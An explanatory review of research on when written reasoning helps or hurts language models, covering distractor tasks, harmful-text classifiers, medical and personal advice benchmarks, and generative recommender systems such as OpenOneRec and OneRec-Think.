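In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning might make answers worse. In one type of prompt, the user has an apple and an orange, gives as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to around 85–90%. In its reasoning traces, the model sometimes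 reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted little. Other models had mixed results, and Qwen3-32B improved. Putting several worked examples in the prompt largely corrected the misplaced weight on sleep and stress. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

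The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways, which sometimes gave different results. They either asked for a particular amount of reasoning, or let the model reason freely, drew five answers to each question and sorted them by reasoning length. When DeepSeek-R1 reasoned freely about questions with five distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest traces to 30% on the longest, but this decline did not appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. A model that has already made an error may reason for longer as it tries to recover, so errors can cause long reasoning as well as result from it. The controlled results, such as those for Claude Opus 4, are therefore better evidence that longer reasoning itself makes answers worse.

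*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the sorting method on other benchmarks. Without distractors, answers with longer reasoning traces were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. When the researchers added misleading material to the prompts, answers with longer traces were less accurate for every model and benchmark. This supports the original finding about distractors, but it has the same weakness because it relies on the sorting method.

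Reasoning can also make answers slightly worse when the task is already easy for a model. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes with reasoning on, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same with and without reasoning on tasks where it was already nearly perfect.

### Higher accuracy, but worse at avoiding false alarms

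Reasoning can raise a classifier's accuracy while making it less useful. A classifier for harmful text scores each text from 0 to 1 and flags those above a threshold. Its recall is the share of harmful texts it flags. A company that checks millions of messages may accept false alarms on at most 1% of the harmless ones, and can raise the threshold to meet that limit.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested how well models detect unsafe text, and answers that their source documents do not support, with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally improved accuracy. But with the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, a Llama model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text caught 40.0% of it without reasoning and 13.8% with reasoning. Reasoning also lowered the share caught by QwQ-32B, which did not have that fine-tuning, from 30.6% to 16.8%.

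An invented example shows how both results can be true. Take 1,000 harmful texts and 1,000 harmless ones, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Harmful texts caught with at most 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 700 | 200 | 75% | 400 |
| Reasoning on | 800 | 100 | 85% | 80 |

With reasoning off, most of the false alarms score between 0.5 and 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes 190 of the 200 false alarms and still flags 400 harmful texts. With reasoning on, nearly every text the classifier flags scores close to 1, whether it is harmful or not. If correct flags and false alarms are completely mixed among these high scores, removing nine-tenths of the false alarms also removes nine-tenths of the correct flags, leaving 80 of the 800 correct flags and a recall of 8%.

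Chegini and colleagues found that this overconfidence grows as the model reasons. They stopped the reasoning after each token and measured how likely the model was to call the text unsafe. For one harmless text, the probability rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% by the end. Each step seems to have made the next step towards the wrong conclusion more likely.

The effect does not appear on every dataset. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit rose from 26.6% with reasoning off to 70.6% with it on. Before the threshold was adjusted, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers in this dataset, so the threshold hardly had to move. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2% and, across the datasets, usually matched or beat the better mode. But averaging requires running the model twice on every text, once with a full reasoning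 trace.

### Whether the answer needs the written steps

The best predictor of these gains and losses is whether the written steps contain information that the answer needs. Zhao and colleagues tested this almost directly. They had GPT-4o summarise each model's reasoning traces, then gave that model the summaries in place of the originals. QwQ-32B scored 48.2% on MMLU-Pro with no trace, 72.9% with its full trace and 76.1% with the summary. The summary removed most of the tokens but kept the gain, so the gain must have come mainly from the trace's content. GPT-4o may have corrected some mistakes while summarising, which would raise the score with the summary. R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost some of its gain with the summary, scoring 41.2% with no trace, 63.1% with the summary and 71.6% with the full trace.

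A long calculation, such as finding a greatest common divisor, needs written steps. If a model miscounts the keys on a ring in a photograph, a longer reasoning trace mostly repeats the wrong count. In a question about fruit that includes irrelevant numbers, the first sentence already contains everything the model needs, and further reasoning only gives those numbers more chances to affect the answer. To follow a rule about the last word of a response, the model must get that word right when it writes it, however well the trace describes the rule.

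This condition is better than a simple division between mathematics and everything else because it allows for gains in sorting emotions, generating ideas and planning the structure of a response. However, it is harder to apply in advance. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 13 more factual questions in every hundred correctly at Max effort than without reasoning, even though such questions seem unlikely to benefit from written steps. At High effort, reasoning added almost nothing.

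## Does reasoning improve medical, legal and other personal advice?

Good personal advice requires facts and sometimes a calculation, but it also depends on the person's circumstances and what they care about. Suppose a borrower asks which of two $200,000 loans to take. One charges 5% interest with no fee, and the other charges 4.6% with a $4,000 fee. Ignoring repayments, the second loan saves $800 a year in interest, so it becomes cheaper after five years. Written steps help to find that point, but the right choice depends on how long the borrower will keep the loan. If the borrower doesn't say, a good adviser would ask or give an answer for each case.

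### How researchers grade advice

Health advice is often graded with a rubric. Physicians write criteria for each conversation, such as telling the user when to seek urgent care, and a response earns points for the criteria it meets. OpenAI's HealthBench uses this method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create the benchmark's 5,000 scenarios.

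Another method is to count how often a model agrees with a guideline or an expert's decision, such as the urgency level from 1 to 5 that staff give each patient in emergency triage. However, the reference decision may be wrong. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hospital records in which the levels were nurses' first assessments, and warns that such assessments are prone to mistakes. Simple agreement also treats all errors alike, although rating a patient as less urgent than they are is usually more dangerous than rating them as more urgent.

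Graders can also compare two responses and pick the better one, ideally without knowing who wrote them. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered health questions with unlimited time and internet access. A second panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, above the physicians' answers. Physician-written responses scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinicians' tasks that uses different conversations and is graded with a rubric. They scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, while GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4.

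Personal advice often has no single right answer to grade against. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes clinicians who saw predictions that the choice of treatment would make no significant difference to one patient's risk of death. Some found this reassuring and followed their usual practice. A test that accepted only one of those treatments would mark the others wrong for no medical reason. Emotional support is even harder to grade. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the correlation between human raters of emotional support at only about 0.45.

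### OpenAI's health scores with more and less reasoning

OpenAI publishes health scores in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. For several generations it has released a reasoning model alongside a faster one. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning model scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations, and the fast model scored 25.5%. OpenAI also reports that the reasoning model made fewer errors of three kinds. It gave inaccurate information in 1.6% of a set of challenging conversations, compared with 3.6% for the fast model. It failed to inform the user properly in 0.4% of possibly urgent situations, compared with 1.8%. The fast model failed to adjust for local health conditions 5.3% of the time, and the reasoning model never did.

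Some of that gap on HealthBench Hard may come from length, because a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI now corrects for this with a formula:

adjusted score = raw score − k × (length in characters − 2,000)/500

The penalty k is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 64.2, and its responses averaged 4,222 characters, which is 2,222 over the 2,000-character threshold. The length adjustment subtracts 2.99 × 2,222/500, or about 13.3 points, which leaves 50.9.

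The table takes the reasoning models' scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and the scores of their faster counterparts from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

| Test | Generation | Instant, adjusted | Reasoning, adjusted | Adjusted gap | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-5.1 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 1.3 | 13.4 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.2 | 50.6 | 56.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
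| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 | 51.4 | 56.5 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.1 | 37.6 | 39.6 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.2 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.5 | 38.4 | 51.8 | 13.4 | 16.5 |

Correcting for answer length removes nine-tenths of the gap on HealthBench for GPT-5.1. Most of the gap remains for the two later generations, so longer answers can't fully explain it. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that at least two physicians validated, all six models scored between 94.4 and 95.6, which leaves little room for reasoning to improve the score.

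These gaps don't measure the effect of reasoning alone. GPT-5.5 Instant runs at low reasoning effort, so at least one of the fast models still reasons a little. It is also weaker in other ways, scoring below GPT-5.5 Thinking on cybersecurity tests even when OpenAI set Instant's reasoning effort very high. OpenAI's June 2026 article says that GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well as the company's best reasoning models on a combination of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional. That is hard to reconcile with a 13.4-point gap on HealthBench Professional, unless the other tests in the combination show much smaller gaps.

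Moving to a newer model can raise scores as much as moving to a reasoning version of the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, higher than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI ran its safety tests of that version at the lowest reasoning setting and may have done the same for the health test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 64.7 for the later GPT-6 Astra. It recommends HealthBench Professional because scores on the original HealthBench are approaching the limit set by noise in the test.

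A comparison within one small model suggests that reasoning modestly improves medical answers. Wizwand's leaderboard *Medical Knowledge on HealthBench (Pass@1)* lists Qwen3-4B at 85.3 with reasoning and 83.3 without. Four entries for different training methods scored 1.1 to 2.3 points higher with reasoning.

### Treatment, diagnosis and triage

There is little direct evidence on whether reasoning helps models choose treatments. *Intelligence without intuition* describes a study by Safran and Yaşasın in which one physiotherapist wrote three fictional cases and another rated the treatment plans of three models. *Intelligence without intuition* reports that DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. The two models come from different companies and differ in their training, so we can't tell from this result what reasoning contributed. Three cases and one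 rater are also too few to rank the models reliably.

*Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (2025) compared how a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model planned radiation treatment for 41 patients. The reasoning model weighed trade-offs 609 times in its text, compared with 7 times for the other model. The reasoning model also made a fifth as many format errors, with a median of zero per patient instead of three. Fewer format errors make a planning system more dependable but don't improve the treatment itself.

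Reasoning has sometimes made models worse at diagnosis, which is a step towards medical advice. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, at three sizes. At the smallest and largest sizes, the reasoning version scored lower on diagnosis in most of the eight specialties. At 32 billion parameters, the largest drop was in kidney disease, where the share of completely wrong diagnoses rose from 17.2% without reasoning to 31.0% with it.

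Lee and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step prompting for triage, mainly using GPT-4o. They used teaching cases from a triage handbook and the records of 580 patients from a Korean hospital and 1,000 from a US hospital. In some runs, the prompt also contained 40 similar past cases with their urgency levels. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom the model chose the reference urgency level.

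| Prompt | Handbook | Korean records | US records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 78.7 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| Step by step | 80.9 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| Similar cases, direct answer | 82.0 | 71.8 | 67.8 |
| Similar cases, step by step | 76.4 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

Step-by-step prompting helped slightly on the handbook cases, which include full descriptions, but made no difference on the Korean records and lowered agreement on the US ones. Showing the model similar past cases helped far more, and adding step-by-step prompting then removed some of that benefit. Lee and colleagues note that triage rules differ between hospitals and that staff often learn them on the job, so a model is unlikely to have read them. Similar cases can show the model how staff apply a local rule it has never seen, which it can't work out by reasoning alone.

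This experiment tested a prompt, and a model trained to reason might behave differently. The researchers also tested one such model, o3-mini. With direct prompts, it matched the reference level for 60.4% of the Korean patients, a higher share than GPT-4o, but for only 49.1% of the US patients, a lower share than GPT-4o. The two models differ in too many ways to tell from these results whether reasoning helps or hurts.

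### Clinical notes

The clearest case of reasoning making results worse comes from a related task, writing up medical consultations. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had three models write SOAP notes from transcripts of the same 326 conversations between clinicians and patients, with the models' built-in reasoning on and off. A SOAP note is a standard format that records what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, the assessment and the plan.

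The conversations came from three benchmarks: 250 synthetic dialogues from OMI Health, 66 role-played visits from ACI-Bench and 10 mock primary-care consultations from PriMock57. Faisal scored each note from 0 to 1 by averaging seven measures of its similarity to a reference note. Two judge models also rated the notes from 1 to 5. Each cell in the table gives the score with reasoning off and then on, weighting the three benchmarks equally.

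| Model | Similarity to reference | GPT-5.4 mini as judge | Gemma-4-E4B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 → 0.454 | 4.10 → 3.28 | 4.70 → 3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 → 0.500 | 3.99 → 3.97 | 4.50 → 4.56 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 → 0.494 | 3.95 → 3.93 | 4.38 → 4.50 |

GPT-5.4 wrote the best notes with reasoning off and the worst with it on. Turning reasoning on lowered its similarity score by 0.033 on OMI Health, 0.063 on ACI-Bench and 0.088 on PriMock57. Adding one example note to the prompt reduced the average drop from 0.061 to 0.043. The other two models' scores barely changed, and one judge slightly preferred their notes with reasoning on.

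Weighting the datasets equally makes the loss look larger, because the ten PriMock57 notes count for a third of the result. On those ten, GPT-5.4 mini's average rating of the GPT-5.4 notes fell from 4.1 to 2.5. If every note counted equally, the overall drop would be about 0.40 points instead of 0.82. That is still a clear drop, although synthetic dialogues would then account for most of the result. No clinician rated the notes, and Faisal warns that the judge models' ratings may partly reflect how closely the notes match the reference's wording.

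Writing notes differs from giving advice. The prompt told the models to use only what the conversation stated and not to infer anything, and the plan section records what the clinician has already decided. Adding a sensible diagnosis that nobody mentioned makes a note worse, but it might improve advice. The result does fit a wider pattern, as Faisal cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 86.3% of 95 models did consistently worse with step-by-step prompting across 87 tasks that involved understanding clinical text.

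### Caution, follow-up questions and consistency

Reasoning seems to make a model better at asking for missing facts, at least when its job is to interview someone. In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B question people playing patients in 66 standard cases. Each case had a checklist of facts that a good history should include. Three physicians judged how much of the checklist the model's questions covered, without knowing which setting had produced each of its transcripts.

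With a detailed prompt that set out how to take a medical history, coverage was 72.3% with reasoning and about 60% without it. With a minimal prompt, coverage was about 60% with reasoning and a little over 50% without it. Reasoning alone and the detailed prompt alone therefore raised coverage by about the same amount, and using both raised it by more than the sum of those gains. The differences were largest for past illnesses and family history. Even the minimal prompt told the model to interview the patient, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning makes a model ask questions before answering when a user simply requests advice.

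People who talk about grief, loneliness and similar troubles may want someone to listen rather than a list of solutions. Huang and colleagues scored models' restraint in giving advice in such conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. Turning on reasoning made no clear difference across 11 models. The average score rose by 0.17 (95% interval −0.17 to +0.57), and no model became significantly worse.

Huang and colleagues had earlier concluded from a comparison of different models that reasoning hurts, but they retracted that conclusion after this test. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 2.44 points lower on restraint than GPT-4.1, a standard model, and this gap could be mistaken for a large effect of reasoning. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. GPT-5 could still hold back when asked, so the two models differed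 more in default style than in ability.

Besides restraint, caution includes recognising when someone needs care quickly. The GPT-5 model that reasons failed in 0.4% of urgent situations and its fast sibling in 1.8%, which suggests that reasoning may help a model do this. These results don't measure hedging, which would require counting how often a model qualifies its advice and checking whether the qualifications are justified.

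Reasoning may make models' answers vary more when the same question is repeated. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports a test in which models classified hospital discharge summaries several times. Non-reasoning models gave the same classification in every run for 91% of the summaries on average, and reasoning models for about 84%. A possible cause is that reasoning models sample a new trace in each run, which can change the answer. However, the two averages come from different models. The test also repeated identical inputs, and reasoning could have a larger, smaller or even opposite effect on consistency when someone rewords a question.

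### Legal, financial and purchase advice

No published study seems to compare one model with and without reasoning on legal, financial or purchase advice. The closest evidence is OpenAI's count of factual errors on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, where GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. OpenAI doesn't report the three fields separately or test the same model with and without reasoning. The count also covers only factual errors, and factually correct advice can still be wrong for the person who receives it.

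Reasoning probably helps with the parts of such advice that need a calculation, such as finding the five-year point in the loan example. It is unclear whether reasoning also makes a model more likely to ask how long the borrower will keep the loan. An experiment could test this by leaving that fact out of the request and counting how often the model asks for it with and without reasoning.

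## Does a recommender system pick better items when it reasons first?

A recommender system picks items for a user, such as videos, products or advertisements. It usually works from a record of what the user watched, bought or clicked, rather than from a question. In the standard test, the system sees all but the end of that record and predicts the items that come next. Early studies found that reasoning helped language models predict people's tastes, but most of these studies asked how a user would respond to one given item. In a later test of a model that picks from a whole catalogue, turning on reasoning made the picks clearly worse for advertisements and products and barely changed them for videos.

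### How a language model names an item

Traditional recommender systems compute a score for each candidate item and show the user the K highest-scoring items, as Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*. A generative recommender instead writes out the item it predicts. Titles can be long, and several items may share one, so many systems identify each item by a Semantic ID, a short sequence of tokens.

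The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes how to make these IDs. A network condenses an item's pictures, text and sound into a list of numbers. A clustering program finds the nearest of 8,192 cluster centres to that list, which gives the first token. It then encodes the difference between the list and that centre in the same way to get the second token, and repeats the step on what remains to get the third. Three tokens allow about 550 billion combinations. The first token is the coarsest, so similar items tend to share it. In an invented example, the first token might cover kitchen equipment, the second coffee machines and the third one particular espresso machine.

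The model generates the ID token by token, as it would generate words, so an item's probability is the product of three probabilities, one for each token. Beam search produces a list of items by keeping a fixed number of the most likely partial IDs at each step and extending each by one token. *OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds reasoning by having the model write a trace before the first token of the ID, so all three probabilities depend on the trace as well as the history.

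### How to score a list of items

Recall@K is the share of the correct items that appear in a model's top K recommendations. Pass@K is 1 if the top K contains at least one correct item and 0 otherwise. If a user later clicks five advertisements and the model's list of ten contains one of them, Recall@10 is 0.2 and Pass@10 is 1.

NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more credit for correct items near the top. A correct item at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, and the score is the total divided by the highest total that any list could earn:

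NDCG@K = points earned in the top K / points for the best possible list

If the user had clicked only one advertisement, a list that ranked it third would score 1/log₂(4) = 0.5. With five correct items, the best possible list would put them in the first five places and have a total of 2.95 points, so the score is 0.5/2.95, or about 0.17.

Whether a score is good depends on the number of candidates. If a model only has to sort ten items, one of them correct, a random order gives an average NDCG@10 of 0.45. Ten random picks from a catalogue of 79,185 advertisements would find about 0.013% of the correct ones.

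### Early gains in predicting ratings

Tsai, Kraft and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLM Reasoning Enhances Personalized Recommender Systems*, found early evidence that reasoning helps. They had Google's PaLM 2-M predict how many stars, from one to five, a user would give a new product. The prompt described the product and listed four to ten of the user's past purchases, with ratings and reviews. Asking the model to reason before predicting the rating raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 23% to 37% for beauty products and from 29% to 40% for films and television. Without reasoning, the model did slightly worse than simply predicting the user's average past rating.

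Each of these figures comes from 500 examples, so gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. However, they depended on the review text. When the researchers removed it, accuracy with reasoning fell to 21% and 28%, about the same as without reasoning. A review might show whether someone liked *Top Gun* for its aeroplanes or for Tom Cruise, which a star rating alone can't. The researchers also balanced the test so that each rating appeared equally often. In the original data, more than 60% of ratings were five stars, so always guessing five stars would be right that often.

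They also fine-tuned two copies of a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, one to give only the rating and the other to write reasoning first, using examples written by PaLM 2-M. Reasoning raised exact accuracy by only one or two percentage points, which could be chance. The average error fell more clearly for films and television, from 1.27 to 1.17 stars, than for beauty products, from 1.31 to 1.24. Distillation may explain part of these small gains, because the reasoning copy also learned from a stronger model's writing.

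Other early work compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item the user liked than to one the user didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. In *ReasoningRec* (2024), reasoning raised the AUC of the open model Mixtral on beauty products from 0.646 to 0.693 without fine-tuning.

*RALLREC+* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported less consistent results from comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The task was to predict whether a user would respond to an item. The reasoning model was more accurate on all three datasets, and its AUC was higher on two of them. On the third, Amazon films and television, its accuracy was 78% compared with 47% for the other model, but its AUC was 0.687 compared with 0.703. It was much better there at choosing the cutoff between yes and no but slightly worse at ranking items,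 which is what a recommender system has to do. The two models also differ in training, so these differences can't be attributed to the trace alone.

### Gains from reasoning, training and tools

Later systems combine reasoning with other improvements. In *Think before Recommendation*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to analyse the user and the item, compare the two and then predict a rating. They trained their best version, RecOne, first on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and then with reinforcement learning. On Amazon music ratings, its average error was 0.382 stars, compared with 0.535 for the best earlier method.

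The researchers then removed one component at a time. A version that gave its rating directly made larger errors than the full system, so the written steps seem to help. But the worst version kept the reasoning and dropped the reinforcement learning. On the music data, this model, trained only to imitate reasoning traces, had an average error of 0.647 stars, compared with 0.619 for matrix factorisation, a long-established method that finds patterns in a table of users' ratings and writes no text. In this system, reinforcement learning therefore mattered more than whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

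The choice of measure may also flatter the system. For a true rating y and a prediction ŷ, the reward was

1 − |y − ŷ|/4

with a small bonus or penalty for format. The training therefore directly reduced the average error on which Kong and colleagues report their largest gains. RecZero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, had a lower average error than every earlier method on all three datasets. On two of them, however, it did worse than the best earlier method on root mean square error, which penalises large misses more heavily.

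In *RecThinker*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B tools to look up a user's profile and history, item details, similar users and a graph of related items. The model ranked ten candidates for each user, one correct and nine random. After training, it beat the best earlier method on all four test sets by 0.04 to 0.07 in NDCG@10. On a sparse CD dataset, for example, it scored 0.617, compared with 0.553 for the best earlier method. A random order would score about 0.45.

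Every version of RecThinker reasoned before answering, so the study can't show how much the reasoning contributed. The other comparisons suggest that much of the gain came from other parts of the system. Before any extra training, QwQ-32B with the tools scored about the same as the best earlier methods. Training then added 0.04 to 0.07. Removing the history tool from the trained system lowered its score by 0.07 to 0.11, more than removing any other tool and generally more than omitting the training. Each test set had only 100 users. On the sparse CD data, RecThinker ranked the correct item first for 31% of them, compared with 27% for the best earlier method, a difference of about four people.

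OneRec-Think is a better test of the task itself because it generates Semantic IDs. On Amazon beauty products, the basic model's Recall@10 was 0.0654. Training it to connect item tokens with ordinary language raised this to 0.0735, and adding reasoning raised it to 0.0791. The last gain combines the effects of writing a trace and of further training, because the reasoning version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on traces and reinforcement learning. The histories in this dataset were so short that the researchers built the fine-tuning traces by hand from product categories.

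### The same recommender with reasoning on and off

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Thinking Hurts*, removed that problem by running the same model with and without reasoning. They tested two sizes of OpenOneRec, an open recommender from Kuaishou, as released. The model used up to 100 past interactions to predict which advertisements users would click, which products they would buy and which short videos they would engage with. Scores in the table are multiplied by 100, so a Recall@10 of 3.93 means that a list of ten contained an average of 3.93% of the correct items.

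| Items | Parameters | Recall@10, off | Recall@10, on | NDCG@10, off | NDCG@10, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 1.7 billion | 2.96 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 1.41 |
| Advertisements | 8 billion | 3.93 | 2.08 | 2.86 | 1.50 |
| Products | 1.7 billion | 3.02 | 2.28 | 2.60 | 1.95 |
| Products | 8 billion | 3.78 | 2.61 | 3.28 | 2.28 |
| Videos | 1.7 billion | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Videos | 8 billion | 2.04 | 2.02 | 2.46 | 2.42 |

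The larger model lost 47% of its recall on advertisements and 31% on products when it reasoned first. The smaller model lost 32% and 25%. The paper's abstract gives the loss as up to 25%, which matches only the smaller model's result on products. The advertisement and product tests each covered almost 28,000 users, so losses this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Low scores are normal when a model has to choose from a whole catalogue. In the advertisement test, the model had to predict an average of 5.4 clicked advertisements per user. If recall was about the same for users with few and many clicks, 100 lists from the larger model would contain roughly 21 correct advertisements without reasoning and 11 with it. Reasoning also removed almost all of the larger model's advantage. With reasoning on, its recall on advertisements was only 0.08 points higher than the smaller model's.

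Videos were the exception. Recall hardly changed, and the smaller model's NDCG@10 rose from 1.92 to 1.97. But OpenOneRec often wrote no reasoning trace for videos even with reasoning on, so the two modes probably worked the same way in many cases. The results are therefore only weak evidence that reasoning is harmless for videos.

A comparison between different systems would have hidden these losses, because even with reasoning on, the larger OpenOneRec found about twice as many of the correct advertisements as LC-Rec, the best older system tested.

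Kuaishou's own researchers report the same problem in the *OneReason Technical Report*, where reasoning gave no significant advantage on recommendation benchmarks in either OpenOneRec or OneRec-Think. That casts doubt on how much of OneRec-Think's gain on beauty products came from the reasoning trace. The report also describes a newer model that does better with reasoning on, so the loss isn't inevitable.

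### What offline accuracy leaves out

These offline tests compare predictions with past behaviour, and users could only click on items that an earlier system showed them. If reasoning led a model to a good item that the user had never seen, the test would count it as a mistake. This affects both modes, but it would hurt reasoning more if the traces led the model away from the kinds of items the earlier system tended to show. The tests therefore can't rule out that some of OpenOneRec's apparent losses came from counting reasonable suggestions as mistakes, although nothing in the results indicates that this happened.

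Accuracy also doesn't measure the variety of what a system recommends. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live test of a Kuaishou recommender that writes no reasoning. People spent more time in the app and interacted more with videos, but views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its Lite version. None of the comparisons with and without reasoning measured the effect on new items.

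A reasoning trace can also explain why the system chose an item, which may be valuable even if the choice is no better. However, the explanations are not always true. Tsai and colleagues had three raters assess each of 100 pieces of reasoning. The raters judged about 63% to be free of invented facts and gave an average score of 2.8 out of 5 for insight. Someone who had bought make-up many times would probably lose trust in the system if they read that it recommended a concealer because they had never bought any.

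Finally, reasoning takes time. *Why Thinking Hurts* uses typical generation speeds to estimate that the larger OpenOneRec would need about 7 seconds to recommend products without reasoning and 65 seconds with it, while the smaller model would need about 3 and 26 seconds. OneRec-V2 responds in 36 milliseconds on Kuaishou's own servers. Faster hardware and software would reduce the estimated times, but even a few seconds is too long to wait for each new set of recommendations in a video feed.

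### Live tests

Liu and colleagues tested OneRec-Think on 1.29% of Kuaishou's traffic for a week and compared those users' behaviour with that of other users. Time in the app rose by 0.159%, the number of videos people forwarded by 0.758% and likes by 0.019%. These changes are small, but according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a 0.1% rise in time in the app is statistically significant on Kuaishou. Liu and colleagues repeated the test at other times and again found significant gains.

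To avoid the delay, OneRec-Think's full model writes the trace and the first two tokens of the Semantic ID in advance. When the user opens the app, a faster model supplies the last token without written reasoning. Kuaishou updates this faster model in real time. The trace can therefore influence the general kind of video but not the final choice, and it can't reflect anything the user has watched since the full model wrote it.

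The comparison group used Kuaishou's existing recommender, which doesn't reason and was also trained differently from OneRec-Think. The test shows that the new system as a whole kept people in the app slightly longer. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kuaishou would have to give both groups the same model and prepare the first two tokens in advance for both, using a reasoning trace for only one group.

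The original OneRec achieved larger gains without any written reasoning. When it used a second model to select among its suggestions, it increased time spent in the main app by 0.54% and in the Lite version by 1.24%. But its baseline was an older and probably weaker recommender, so these figures don't show that OneRec's changes helped more than OneRec-Think's.

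## Why can written reasoning worsen item recommendations, and what reverses the loss?

When the larger OpenOneRec model reasoned first, it lost nearly half of its recall on advertisements and almost a third on products. The most likely explanation is that a reasoning trace describes a user's tastes in general terms and pulls the prediction towards that description, while choosing the right item depends on details in the record of past items. Better training can reverse the loss, but reasoning then usually beats standard mode by less than 10%, and training on traces can help even when the model writes none.

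### How the trace competes with the user's history

Zhang and colleagues, who measured OpenOneRec's losses, looked for the cause in the smaller model, using 300 test cases for products and 300 for advertisements. In a transformer, attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They measured the share of attention that went to the Semantic IDs in the user's history just before the model wrote its recommendation. Reasoning lowered this share by 9.6% for products and 15.5% for advertisements.

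Some of that fall is inevitable, because the trace adds up to 256 tokens that compete for the same total. A lower share in one layer also doesn't prove that the model made less use of the history. The researchers therefore looked at the scores the model gave to all 8,192 possible first tokens of the ID. They computed two differences for each token:

effect of the trace = score(history and trace) − score(history)

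pull of the text = score(trace alone) − score(history)

For products, the correlation between the two differences was 0.68, so adding the trace tended to move the scores towards what the trace alone would predict. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the history score appears in both differences. That overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 if the three sets of scores were unrelated and equally spread out.

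Zhang and colleagues then replaced parts of the input with a blank token. As they blanked out up to 90% of the product history, the correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.96. This is unsurprising, because a model with almost no history must rely mostly on the trace. But blanking out 90% of the trace also raised the correlation, to 0.87, and attention to the history recovered by only 1.5%. They conclude that a stretch of text influences the prediction even when most of its words are gone. Another possibility is that the correlation is a poor measure of how much the model relies on the trace, since it rises whichever part of the input is missing.

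Shortening the trace had a clearer effect. When only its first 32 tokens were kept, attention to the product history returned to its standard-mode level of about 24%. The scores moved back less than the attention did. Shortening a trace also removes some of its content, so this test can't completely separate the effect of length from that of content.

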